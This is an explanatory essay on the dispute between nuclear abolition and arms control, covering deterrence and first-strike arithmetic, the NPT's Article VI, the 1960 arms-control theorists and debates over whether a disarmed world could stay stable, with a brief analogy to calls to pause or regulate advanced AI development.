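# Abolition versus Arms Control: The Dispute over Nuclear Weapons and Its Counterpart in AI

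## What is the difference between abolition and arms control?

Nuclear abolition and nuclear arms control are the two main programmes of people who have opposed the nuclear arms race. Abolition means eliminating all nuclear weapons, as an aim of policy and not only a distant hope. Arms control means restraint, agreed or tacit, that makes war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for, whether or not anyone cuts weapons. Supporters of the two have often worked together, and some people have supported both, but since about 1960 they have also been at odds. Many abolitionists fear that arms control makes nuclear weapons respectable, while many arms controllers fear that abolition is unreachable or that a world without nuclear weapons would be dangerous. Since 2023 a similar dispute has divided people who worry about the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Some want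 developers to stop, and others want rules that tighten as the systems become more capable.

### Deterrence, strikes and stability

Abolition and arms control are both responses to deterrence, the practice of preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. The threat depends on the weapons that would survive an attack. Strategists therefore distinguish a first strike, an attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces, from a second strike, the retaliation by whatever survives. A state with a secure second strike can wait to see whether an alarm is false. If its forces might not survive, it has a reason to fire early in a crisis, and its enemy, knowing this, has a reason to fire even earlier.

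Two rivals with the same number of missiles can be in either of these situations, depending on how many warheads each missile carries. Suppose that each side has 100 missiles in silos, that each missile carries one warhead, and that a warhead destroys its target silo four times in five. If one side fires all its missiles at the other's silos, it has none left and its rival has about 20. If each missile instead carries ten warheads that can fly to separate targets, a design known as MIRV, the attacker can do the same damage with ten missiles, which leaves it with 90 against its rival's 20 or so.

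Arms controllers seek strategic stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis or by building more weapons. They may therefore welcome a new missile submarine, because an enemy cannot find it, and object to a cut that leaves the remaining missiles easier to hit. This looks perverse to an abolitionist, who wants to eliminate all nuclear weapons.

The worry about first strikes outlived the Cold War. In a June 2016 editorial, the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, wrote that American nuclear forces could withstand "even a massive attack" and still answer with a devastating blow. It added that Russia keeps much of its own force ready to launch under attack, largely because it fears a disarming strike by the United States. As a remedy, the association proposed that the United States pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. The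 international lawyer Richard Falk reprinted the editorial in *Why Arms Control is the Enemy of Nuclear Disarmament* (2016) as evidence against the association.

Disarmament is the partial or complete removal of weapons, so abolition is complete disarmament for one class of weapon. General and complete disarmament would remove all national armed forces beyond those needed for internal order, and both superpowers professed it as their official goal around 1960. Arms control overlaps with disarmament when a treaty cuts arsenals, but it also includes measures that don't reduce weapons, such as a hotline between two capitals.

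### Two questions in one dispute

People who argue about abolition and arms control often disagree about both the end state, which may be zero weapons or stable deterrence, and the route to it. A state can disarm unilaterally, two rivals can bargain with each other, or many states can agree on a series of steps. States without nuclear weapons can also outlaw them first, to stigmatize the states that have them.

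The political scientist Joelien Pretorius (2017) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* for banning nuclear weapons before dismantling them, shortly before states negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW). She expected a ban to stigmatise the weapons, as the campaign against slavery had stigmatised slave-owning, rather than compel any state to disarm. The stigma would create the conditions for governments to do the technical work of dismantling later. The treaty had 75 states parties by the opening of its first review conference, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), a reprint of a UN report. No nuclear-armed state has joined.

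Others see arms control as the route to abolition. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit*, a statement for a 2026 treaty conference, asked all states to reaffirm their obligation to accomplish the "total elimination" of nuclear weapons. It also recommended a freeze on launchers, arguing that this would not weaken any country's ability to deter a nuclear attack. Those who endorse both positions want to eliminate nuclear weapons eventually and maintain deterrence until then.

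| Route | Toward zero weapons | Toward stable deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | British campaigners who wanted their country to give up its bomb without waiting for Moscow | Supporters of self-restraint that keeps the retaliatory force, such as a pledge of no first use |
| Bilateral | Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, who discussed elimination at Reykjavik in 1986 | American and Soviet negotiators who capped missile launchers in the 1970s |
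| Step by step, among many states | Arms Control Association, with abolition as the goal and arms control as the route | The US government in 2026, which proposed talks on "strategic stability" among the nuclear powers |
| Prohibition first | Pretorius and the campaigners for the TPNW | Nobody, since a ban on possession leaves nothing to deter with |

Falk also wants to move to zero nuclear weapons "by verified stages", which puts him in the same category as the Association he attacks, with the same goal and, on paper, the same route. They disagree about whether a step that isn't part of a plan for zero brings zero any closer.

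### What each camp fears in the other

Falk complains that arms controllers "seek to stabilize nuclearism", his word for the settled reliance on nuclear weapons. They treat disarmament as an "ultimate" goal, he wrote, "that is, as no goal at all". He argues that the success of arms control makes disarmament harder to pursue. Each sensible measure makes an accident or a needless deployment less likely. The remaining arsenal then looks safer and the logic of deterrence sounder, so a political leader has less reason to start on disarmament, which would be uncertain and contentious. Eventually, anyone who still calls for eliminating nuclear weapons seems to be offering "superfluous idealism, at best".

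Pretorius grants that arms control is useful but argues that deterrence makes it difficult, because an enemy must believe that the weapons might be fired. An arms controller who accepts deterrence must therefore limit the weapons while keeping the threat to use them credible, even though the agreements are meant to reduce the dangers of that threat.

William Foster, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the 1960s, expressed the opposite worry in May 1967, when he went to Tokyo to win Japan's support for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018) includes the declassified American record of his meeting with Japan's foreign minister, Takeo Miki. Miki told him that the treaty should lead to "disarmament rather than just a weapons freeze". Foster said he agreed, and listed as goals an end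 to the production of bomb material and the destruction of thousands of warheads, but he insisted that Washington had to pursue such goals "one step at a time". He did not believe negotiators could "still get a meaningful treaty" if they wrote those goals into the text. He instead offered a statement of intentions and a later conference to review progress.

So Foster feared that people who held out for everything would lose what was on offer. He got his treaty. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, credits the treaty and the institutions around it with averting a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. Nobody can verify that number, but Foster thought a more ambitious draft would forfeit this kind of gain. Daryl Kimball, the Arms Control Association's executive director, still makes a similar argument. In AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation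 treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026), he called for "pragmatic leadership and diplomacy" to address the dangers of an unconstrained build-up, new nuclear tests and an Iranian bomb. These dangers are near at hand, and governments can respond to them without first settling whether to eliminate nuclear weapons.

Many arms controllers also object that states might cheat on the way to zero and that a renewed race would be worse than the present balance. Falk replied in *Arms Control & Disarmament* (2020) that inaction is mainly due to "militarist habits and geopolitical calculations" rather than this fear. As evidence, he claimed that measures such as no first use rarely motivate champions of arms control. This point is weak, because the editorial he had reprinted four years earlier was a plea for no first use. His objection to the editorial's reasoning is stronger. Its editors argued that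 the United States could safely make the pledge because its conventional forces outmatch everyone else's. A weak state with a strong neighbour can use the same reasoning to conclude that it needs a bomb. In 2020 Falk also supported no first use and changes in alert status that would give leaders more time to decide, so he did not treat the choice as a strict either/or. In practice he is closer to the Association than his titles suggest.

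### Why both camps cite Article VI

The treaty Foster was promoting in Tokyo, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), opened for signature in 1968 and has been in force since 1970. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspection. While drafting the treaty, American officials noticed that these countries had a "fear of being frozen indefinitely into second class status", a phrase Burr found in a memorandum of April 1967.

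Mexico proposed a remedy that September. Its draft article would have required each nuclear-weapon state to negotiate "with all speed and perseverance" and "to arrive at further agreements" on listed subjects, including a ban on all nuclear tests, an end to the manufacture of nuclear weapons and the elimination of stockpiles. American and Soviet negotiators accepted the idea, mainly to win votes for the treaty, and reworked the language. Sweden secured the addition of an explicit reference to nuclear disarmament.

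The result is Article VI, a single sentence. In the official text, UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, every party, armed or not, undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" relating to nuclear disarmament and an end to the nuclear arms race "at an early date". The parties must also pursue negotiations on a treaty on general and complete disarmament "under strict and effective international control". The article omits Mexico's list of subjects and the duty to arrive at agreements, and it sets no deadline for disarmament.

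Arms controllers can point to the words about the arms race, which a cap on missiles plainly serves, and abolitionists can point to the words about disarmament. Lawyers disagree about whether arms control satisfies the disarmament duty. The international lawyer Marco Roscini (2015), in *On Certain Legal Issues Arising from Article VI of the Treaty*, reports one scholar's view that partial limits are incompatible with the article because they do not aim at elimination, and another's that they comply. Roscini takes a middle position, drawing the same distinction as Falk. He holds that arms control is consistent with Article VI as the first step of a good-faith process toward disarmament, but inconsistent with it if the nuclear powers use it to put disarmament off indefinitely.

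Lawyers also dispute whether states must conclude the disarmament negotiations they start. In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main judicial body, gave an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. According to the UN's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the judges held unanimously that states must pursue in good faith and "bring to a conclusion" negotiations on disarmament. Falk reads this as an unconditional duty. Some campaigners have read more into the opinion. Reaching Critical Will's factsheet *International Court of Justice and its 1996 advisory opinion* states that the Court ruled nuclear weapons generally illegal, but the judges found no comprehensive ban on them. They split seven to seven over whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally break the law of war, and the President's casting vote carried a paragraph that left open the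 case of a state fighting for its survival.

Roscini thinks the Court went too far on Article VI itself. To "pursue negotiations" ordinarily means to try, no single state can guarantee a treaty, and the drafting history shows that the superpowers accepted the article because it did not commit them to an outcome. The fate of Mexico's wording supports him. But states still have a duty to try in good faith, which they breach by systematic refusal or abnormal delay. A breach is hard to prove because courts presume good faith and do not infer its absence from a lack of results. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested its bombs, brought cases over the duty to disarm. In 2016 the Court dismissed those it heard, without reaching the merits.

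Governments have used this latitude. At the NPT review conference in spring 2026, an American official said his government had proposed "multilateral strategic stability and arms control" talks because all five nuclear-weapon states have responsibilities under Article VI, according to Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). China's delegate called the proposal an attempt to shift responsibility from the country with the largest arsenal. Many non-nuclear states wanted firmer commitments to disarm. An early draft of the final document included the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension, agreed in 1995, does not imply indefinite possession of the weapons. The last version omitted that sentence, according to the UN's *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), and the conference closed without adopting a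 final document.

### The main episodes

- 1958–61: British campaigners found the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament; the Labour Party conference votes for unilateral disarmament in 1960 and reverses itself a year later.
- 1960–61: American strategists set out a theory of arms control as an alternative to general and complete disarmament.
- 1968: The NPT opens for signature.
- 1972: Washington and Moscow agree their first limits on strategic weapons.
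- 1980–83: The Nuclear Freeze movement grows in the United States.
- 1983: The American Catholic bishops accept deterrence on strict conditions.
- 1983 and 1987: Labour fights and loses two elections on a non-nuclear defence policy, which it drops in 1989.
- 1986: Reagan and Gorbachev discuss abolition at Reykjavik and part without a deal.
- 1987 and 1991: The superpowers sign treaties that eliminate one class of missile and cut strategic arsenals.
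- 1995–96: NPT members extend the treaty indefinitely, and the International Court of Justice gives its opinion.
- 2007: Four former senior American officials and legislators call for a world free of nuclear weapons.
- 2017: A UN conference adopts the TPNW, which enters into force in 2021.
- 2023: An open letter asks AI developers for a six-month pause, and the company Anthropic publishes the first responsible scaling policy, a rule tying further development to safeguards.
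- February 2026: New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expires.
- May 2026: An NPT review conference fails for the third time in a row.
- November–December 2026: The TPNW's members hold their first review conference.

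## Why did strategists turn from disarmament to arms control around 1960?

For fifteen years after 1945, governments that negotiated over nuclear weapons described their goal as disarmament. The idea of negotiating for stability instead came from a small group of mostly American academics, who published it in 1960 and 1961. They had seen the disarmament talks make no progress, and several had concluded that the negotiators were wrong to focus on the number of weapons.

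### The talks that went nowhere

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the first plan for international control of atomic energy. An authority would manage the dangerous parts, and no state could veto action against a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls worked. Within a week the Soviet Union proposed banning the weapons before setting up controls. Each government wanted the other to take the first risk, and they were still arguing over the order fifteen years later.

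On 18 September 1959, the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev proposed to the UN General Assembly that all states disarm completely within four years (*Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*). They would abolish their armies, navies and air forces and keep only police with light firearms. He argued that after a partial cut, every state would still fear attack with the weapons that remained. No state would open its defences to inspectors while its rivals were armed, but once all had disarmed, none would have anything to hide. He was "against control without disarmament" because, in his view, inspectors in an armed world would amount to spies.

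This leaves out the hard part, the four years in between, for which Khrushchev promised only that the controls would match each stage. In the first stage, according to a United Nations record of the later debate, the Soviet Union, the United States and China would cut their forces to 1.7 million men each, and Britain and France to 650,000. He also listed partial measures he would accept if the West rejected the full plan. One was the withdrawal of all foreign troops from European countries, which would have sent American soldiers back across the Atlantic but Soviet soldiers only as far as the other side of Poland.

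Another United Nations record shows that Britain's foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, had presented his own disarmament proposal to the Assembly one meeting earlier. But nobody had anticipated "just how fantastic" Khrushchev's would be, according to Time's *The United Nations*. The Assembly endorsed Khrushchev's goal that November. Ten countries opened talks in Geneva in March 1960, and the Soviet side broke them off in June.

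The United States then adopted the slogan. In June 1961 John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, gave the Soviet diplomat Valerian Zorin a draft that used the phrase "controlled universal disarmament", according to the State Department's *Telegram 5919 to certain diplomatic missions, June 19*. The *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations*, which Zorin and the American ambassador Adlai Stevenson sent to the UN on 20 September, used Khrushchev's wording. In it both governments recommended "general and complete disarmament", which covered nuclear stockpiles. States would disarm in stages, with time limits, and no state could gain a military advantage along the way. Inspectors would have unrestricted access that no state could veto.

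The two governments got their joint text by dropping a sentence about inspection, and they had not agreed on which countries should negotiate. The sentence would have required inspectors to check that a state was not secretly keeping more than its permitted forces, as well as watch it destroy the rest. Khrushchev had rejected such checks on retained forces in 1959. NZPA-Reuter's *Agreement On Aim Of Arms Talks* reported that diplomats still saw the joint text as a breakthrough.

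In *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*, McCloy and his fellow negotiator Arthur Dean explained to Kennedy why he should accept the cut. Refusing could make Washington look as if it were "seeking a pretext to avoid agreement", while a deal would "break Soviet monopoly on general and complete disarmament". They also wanted to warn the press against thinking that disarmament was "just around the corner".

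Michael Krepon, a historian of arms control, argues in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019) that each government ordered the steps of its disarmament plan in a way that was "deliberately objectionable" to the other. The telegram shows that American officials considered how their position would look, though it doesn't prove that they never wanted disarmament. The case that Khrushchev was insincere relies more on inference from the terms he offered. He had shown real restraint, including by unilaterally cutting more than two million men from the Soviet armed forces and halting nuclear tests in 1958.

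### Cooperation between enemies

In 1960, a year before McCloy and Zorin finished their principles, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences published *Arms Control*, a special issue of its journal *Daedalus*. Its editor, Gerald Holton, thought he could not have assembled papers of this quality even a year earlier. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who advised the White House, attributed the thin literature more to a lack of ideas than to secrecy. Holton chose American points of view because any treaty would have to satisfy Washington's policy advisers and the Senate. Nearly all the contributors had worked closely with the government, so they brought to the new field a strong sense of what officials could accept.

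The Harvard economist Thomas Schelling made the case for the new approach in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, which Daedalus reprinted in 2005. He started from the claim that a gain for the Russians need not be a loss for the Americans. Both would suffer in a nuclear war, so both had an interest in reducing the advantage of striking first, even if each side had it equally. Both also wanted to avoid false alarms, to stop third countries from dragging them into a war, and to save money on weapons that cancelled each other out.

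None of this required trust. Schelling thought open distrust would help, because two governments that pretended to trust each other would struggle to see clearly what they had in common. His models were ancient despots who hated each other but still exchanged hostages and drank wine from the same glass.

While disarmers wanted fewer weapons, Schelling asked whether a given weapon made it more tempting to strike first. By this test, a government might reasonably buy more weapons or spend more money. The test also led to some ugly conclusions. A weapon that could kill civilians but could not hit the enemy's missiles was better in one respect, because nobody could use it to escape retaliation. Even radioactive fallout had an advantage, since it works too slowly to help an attacker much.

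Schelling acknowledged that this would cause problems. A submarine that can survive an attack can also move close to a coast and launch one without warning, and a satellite that gives warning one year may be used to pick out targets the next. Experts would disagree, the public could not follow the debate, and by the time diplomats had agreed which missiles to ban, someone might have shown that the ban was a mistake. If negotiators split a deal into parts small enough to analyse, each part might favour one side too obviously for the other to accept.

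Schelling thought countries could get around this problem by showing restraint without a treaty. American and Soviet bombers already kept to certain lines, apparently without any agreement. The two countries had also stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, each expecting to resume if the other did, and Schelling called this a "genuine instance" of arms control. Such restraint needs simple limits that both sides can recognise without discussion. He expected a halt to all tests to last longer than a halt to some, and he thought a rule against any nuclear weapons in a limited war was much more likely to hold than a rule that allowed small ones. This preference for simple limits is in tension with his test for judging weapons, which requires fine distinctions. It also gives some support to people who prefer outright bans.

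The test moratorium soon showed how fragile tacit restraint could be. Khrushchev had told the UN in 1959 that the Soviet Union would test again only if the Western powers did. France, which had never joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, between two rounds of the McCloy–Zorin talks, ending the moratorium after almost three years.

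Schelling also dropped total disarmament as the goal. Diplomats defended each limited measure as a step toward it, but measures against surprise attack preserve a nuclear striking force, so they are hardly steps toward abolishing it. He conceded that stable deterrence was a "poor second best" to a peaceful, disarmed world, although he doubted that a disarmed world would stay disarmed. He cared about how deterrence compared with war. He suggested that if American diplomats had to keep proposing disarmament in public, they should be so obviously insincere that the Russians would look elsewhere for the real message.

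### Illustration: why the number of missiles can mislead

The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool wrote in *On Escalation and Deterrence* (1961) that unprotected first-strike weapons were the "villains of the piece" in the arms control writing of the time, because they tempt the other side to attack first. Even reducing the number of such weapons can leave both sides less secure.

In the earlier example, two rivals had 100 missiles each, and a warhead destroyed a silo four times in five. If each missile carries three warheads instead of one, an attacker can aim two at every silo. Each silo then survives with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, so about 4 of the 100 remain. The attack uses 200 warheads, carried by 67 missiles, and leaves the attacker with 33 missiles. The table compares this with the single-warhead case, and its last two columns change the number of missiles on each side.

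| | 100 missiles, one warhead each | 100 missiles, three warheads each | 50 missiles, three warheads each | 200 missiles, one warhead each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads aimed at each silo | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Missiles the attacker fires | 100 | 67 | 34 | 200 |
| Missiles the attacker keeps | 0 | 33 | 16 | 0 |
| Missiles the defender has left | 20 | 4 | 2 | 40 |

Halving the three-warhead forces leaves the victim of an attack with less to retaliate with, while doubling the single-warhead forces leaves it with more. A disarmer would welcome the 50-missile world and deplore the 200-missile one, but the 200-missile world is better by Schelling's test.

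The example is artificial. No country had deployed MIRVs in 1960, and the arithmetic assumes that the defender does nothing before the warheads land. It also ignores retaliation. Four surviving missiles with three warheads each could still hit twelve cities, and a leader who considers that won't find any of these attacks tempting.

### Three aims, and Bull on the causes of war

Schelling and the young political scientist Morton Halperin set out the new thinking in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Krepon quotes the three aims they gave arms control: "the avoidance of war that neither side wants", reducing the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the scope and violence of a war if one came anyway. They wrote that the aims of arms control and of national military strategy "should be substantially the same". They named no ultimate goal, reasoning that people could not unlearn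 how to destroy themselves.

Schelling had already explained the least intuitive aim, limiting a war, in his essay. A nuclear war might begin by mistake, and both sides might then want to stop before they ran out of weapons. Each would need some way to prove that it meant to stop. The loser might even have to keep some retaliatory weapons, since it would have no other way to hold the winner to a promise. Schelling wanted both governments to think about this beforehand.

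The book reached policymakers unusually directly. It grew partly out of a Harvard–MIT summer study in 1960. The historian David Atkinson writes in Epicenter's *The Power of Restraint in the "Golden Age" of Arms Control* that the authors tried out chapters on a seminar whose members included McGeorge Bundy, soon to be Kennedy's national security adviser. Schelling recalled that officials had the book within two weeks of the inauguration. So when the Kennedy administration endorsed general and complete disarmament that September, some of its members had known the case for arms control since the winter.

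Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar working in London, attacked disarmament more directly. In *The Control of the Arms Race* (1961), he defined arms control as "restraint internationally exercised upon armaments policy". *Disarmament to Arms Control* (Freedman and Michaels, 2019) connects this definition with earlier usage. Bull rejected the belief that arms cause war and that removing them would end it. The best-known champion of disarmament at the time was Philip Noel-Baker, the British Labour politician who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1959.

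Bull thought that this belief mostly mistook a symptom of conflict for its cause. States arm because they are in conflict and because no higher authority protects them. He allowed that an arms race can make a quarrel worse, but some races had ended without a war when the rivals lost the will to continue, as the British and French naval races of the nineteenth century did. He also thought that no treaty could remove the human capacity for organised violence, and that total disarmament would at best leave states with fewer and more primitive weapons.

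This is a strong objection to general and complete disarmament, whose supporters promised an end to war, but a weaker one to the abolition of nuclear weapons. An abolitionist can accept everything Bull says about the causes of war and still think fewer and more primitive weapons would be a great improvement on hydrogen bombs.

### Fromm's dissent

The editors of Daedalus also asked for the opposite case, and the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm made it in "The Case for Unilateral Disarmament". He made two proposals. One, which he thought practical, came from the psychologist Charles Osgood. Under it, a government would announce in advance that it was giving up something of military value, though not enough to cripple itself. The enemy would be able to see that it faced less of a threat and what an equivalent step of its own would be, but would not have to promise anything first. Fromm's examples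 included stopping nuclear tests, evacuating a military base or two and ending West German rearmament.

Schelling's tacit restraint resembled Fromm's approach in that both men hoped one side's restraint would prompt the other's, but their aims differed. Fromm saw each step as a way to reduce mutual suspicion until complete disarmament became possible. Schelling would have been content to stop at any point where neither side wanted to strike first, and his reciprocal steps might include building submarines.

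Fromm also proposed that one superpower disarm completely, whatever the other did, though he granted that neither would do so soon. He argued that deterrence was a disaster even if it worked, because people who live for years under the threat of destruction, and plan the destruction of others, grow frightened and callous. He thought they would lose the freedom that the weapons were supposed to protect. None of Schelling and Halperin's three aims covers this kind of damage.

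Fromm's case depended on his expectation that the Soviet Union would do very little to a disarmed America. He saw Khrushchev's government as conservative and class-ridden, no more devoted to revolution than the Renaissance popes were to the teachings of Christ. He argued that it had no economic need for conquest, since a small rise in productivity would bring in more than any captured territory. If it did occupy Western Europe, it would have to turn tanks and machine guns on protesting workers, which might set off revolts in its own satellites. He complained that his opponents reasoned from what was possible rather than what was probable, which he compared to paranoid logic.

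The complaint is fair, since almost any weapon looks necessary to someone who plans for every possible enemy. But the prediction about tanks was weak even in 1960. Soviet troops had used tanks against Hungarian workers in 1956, and Khrushchev had stayed in power and kept control of Eastern Europe. Fromm admitted that "all these assumptions may be wrong", but he thought it much more likely that a continued arms race would end civilisation. Neither he nor his opponents could measure either risk.

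Among the other contributors, Wiesner did not think that the West could halt the arms race "safely" by acting alone. William Fox, a political scientist at Columbia, thought that the need to preserve the balance of terror ruled out "any single great leap" to complete disarmament. The argument was less polite outside the journal, where the sociologist Irving Horowitz, an advocate of disarmament, classed Schelling among the "new civilian militarists", Atkinson writes. Schelling told Atkinson decades later that he didn't mind being called a Cold Warrior, but that he had wanted deterrence to work "in both directions" so that there could be no war.

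### Brodie's doubts

Bernard Brodie, one of the earliest theorists of nuclear deterrence, questioned the three aims in 1976, after the superpowers had signed their first strategic agreements. Krepon summarises his article in the Stimson Center's *On the Objectives of Arms Control*. Brodie thought the probability of war between the superpowers was "extremely low" and that arms control could do little to change it. He also thought only very small arsenals would make a nuclear war much less destructive. He was most sympathetic to the aim of saving money, citing the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which had spared both countries the cost of missile defences he considered technically poor.

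If Brodie was right, Schelling and Halperin had misjudged what arms control was for. In his view, it could save money, but anyone serious about limiting the damage of a war would have to cut arsenals deeply, as the disarmers had wanted. The aims of preventing war and limiting its damage also conflict. Weapons that can only destroy cities may make a crisis more stable, as Schelling had noticed, but they make the war worse if it comes.

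Governments signed treaties without settling any of this. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) identifies disarmament, stability and advantage over the rival as separate motives for limiting weapons, and argues that successful agreements have served more than one. Supporters of the ABM Treaty used it to pursue all three.

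## Would a world without nuclear weapons be stable?

Schelling doubted in 1960 that a disarmed world would stay disarmed, and he was still working on the problem almost fifty years later. His doubt grew into the main practical argument against abolition. It concerns breakout, in which a state secretly or suddenly acquires weapons that an agreement forbids, and reconstitution, in which a state rebuilds an arsenal it once gave up. The argument is that nobody can remove the knowledge of how to build a bomb, and that a few hidden or rebuilt bombs would matter enormously among rivals that had none. A serious crisis would therefore start a race to rearm, and the winner would have a strong reason to strike before the loser caught up. If these claims are true, abolishing nuclear weapons could make nuclear war more likely.

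Reppy and Kelleher (2017), in *Stability at Low Nuclear Numbers*, argue that a long period of disarmament needs a broader test of stability than the arms controllers' usual one, which is whether either side is tempted to strike first. They also want arrangements to correct themselves, so that a disturbance sets off reactions that push back toward balance. Self-correction is a useful test for a world without nuclear weapons, where the disturbance would be somebody cheating.

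### What people would still know

In his 1962 essay "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament", Schelling argued that a disarmed world would still depend on deterrence, with the ability to rearm taking the place of the weapons. He wrote in a passage reprinted in *Fewer Nukes Could Make the World Less Safe* (2016) that nothing "short of universal brain surgery" can erase the memory of how to build weapons.

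In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) thought the useful question about any country was how many bombs it could produce, and by what date. He gave the example of Switzerland, which does not really have an army but "could have one tomorrow if it decided today". The United States took about five years to build its first two bombs, while India, which has already built some, might need a few weeks or less. He also pointed out that the world had no nuclear weapons in 1939, yet a government invented and used them before the war ended.

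One reply is that people abandon technologies without forgetting how to make them. Common Dreams' *Not Stuck with Nuclear Weapons*, an opinion piece, compares the bomb with the penny-farthing bicycle, which nobody ever disinvented. People gave up the penny-farthing because better bicycles came along, and the comparison would work if governments came to find the bomb useless. But a bomb, unlike a penny-farthing, is worth more to its owner when no one else has one.

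The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995) gave a better reply in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, arguing that much of what weapon designers know is judgement, which they learn from colleagues and tests and cannot fully write down. Britain, for example, needed from January 1947 to October 1952 to build and explode its own bomb, even though its scientists had worked on the wartime American project. If designers retired without training successors, the skill would fade.

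The political scientist Matthew Rendall (2007), in *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation*, concedes that some decades after disarmament a state might need years to reinvent nuclear weapons. He thinks the objection to disarming would then no longer apply. But people would first have to get through those early decades, when many former designers would still be alive and a government could call them back.

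### What a few hidden bombs would be worth

If inspectors missed ten warheads today, it would matter little, because the United States and Russia each have thousands. In a world that was supposed to have no nuclear weapons, those ten would be the only ones. Hudson Institute's *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues*, written when there were almost 50,000 nuclear weapons, rejects total disarmament because anyone who had hidden weapons or bomb material would gain an "extraordinary advantage".

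Enough plutonium for a bomb is easy to hide. Schelling noted that it would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, and that at the bottom of a well it would escape radiation detectors. He thought only the fear of a whistle-blower could put the success of the attempt in doubt. He expected even "responsible" governments to hide some, because each would want material available in case of war and would have to assume that the others had done the same. So a country might cheat a little even if it sincerely wanted the ban to last.

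Governments don't know exactly how much plutonium they have made. *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012), a report by the agency that manages the American stockpile, describes a gap of 2.4 tonnes between the plutonium in its records and the amount it could measure. Most of this is probably measurement error and residue in old equipment. But international inspectors count 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb, so 2.4 tonnes would be enough for 300. The United States has the most open records of any country, so an inspector in Russia or China couldn't expect a more exact count.

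Inspectors can check declared weapons much more reliably, and recent research has removed one old obstacle. An inspector needs to know that an object is a real warhead, while its owner wants to keep the design secret. In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston (2014) proposed a way to do both. Neutrons pass through the object and leave a pattern on a set of detectors. The owner preloads the detectors with the negative of the pattern a real warhead would make, so a real warhead produces a blank. If someone has replaced part of the metal, a shape appears. To stop the owner from loading an incorrect negative, the inspector also tests a trusted reference warhead and chooses at random which detectors to use on which object. In 2016 a team that included Glaser and Goldston showed that the method could tell apart arrangements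 of steel and aluminium cubes.

This would let states dismantle every declared warhead under inspection, but it would not help inspectors find undeclared ones. For those, they need production records, access to suspect sites and people willing to talk. South Africa took apart its six bombs before announcing in 1993 that it had built them. It let inspectors compare its records with its material, and they found no sign that anything was missing. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, an Israeli technician, told a British newspaper about his country's secret weapons. A state hiding bombs would have to keep people like him quiet for decades, though hiding a few kilograms of fissile metal might require only a handful of loyal officials.

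Alex Bollfrass (2009) argued in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, a direct reply to Schelling, that a few hidden bombs would not win a war and that a disarmed world would respond swiftly to a cheat with conventional forces. He is probably right that five bombs can't conquer a large country. But a cheat could seize a province with ordinary troops, then reveal its five bombs to deter others from taking it back.

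Kenneth Waltz, the best-known academic defender of nuclear deterrence, held views that strengthen this objection to Bollfrass. According to The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, he believed that "not much is required to deter", and that a small force was enough if it could survive an attack. If he was right, a handful of hidden bombs might well deter the enforcers. Rendall also thinks that states confronted with a cheating great power would rearm rather than go to war with it.

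It is also unclear who would order enforcement. The arms control scholars George Perkovich and James Acton (2008), in *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*, treated enforcement as a separate problem from verification. Under the UN's present rules, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto action against itself or an ally, which Baruch had tried to rule out in 1946. As Reppy and Kelleher point out, a stronger conventional threat may also make weaker states want nuclear weapons as protection against it.

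Opponents of abolition often reduce the question to trust. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023), a think tank that favours nuclear deterrence, argued that unless human nature changes there is "little or no basis for trusting foes". Some supporters of abolition accept a milder version of this argument. CSBA, a Washington defence think tank, cites the analyst Michael O'Hanlon's view that states would first have to settle the disputes most likely to cause a major war, from Kashmir to Taiwan. This condition is sensible, but it also supports the case against abolition, because if India and Pakistan had settled Kashmir, their arsenals would be far less dangerous and they would have less need to abolish them.

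### The race to rearm

Schelling worried mainly about war rather than peacetime cheating. When a major war broke out or looked likely, every government would have to assume that its rivals were rebuilding their bombs, and would start to rebuild its own. He wrote that the winner of this race might use its first bombs on the enemy's laboratories and factories while building more. It could also threaten to bomb them unless the enemy let the winner's inspectors in to dismantle its programme, or it could try to kill the enemy's leaders. He added that all of these would be "in the interest of self-defense".

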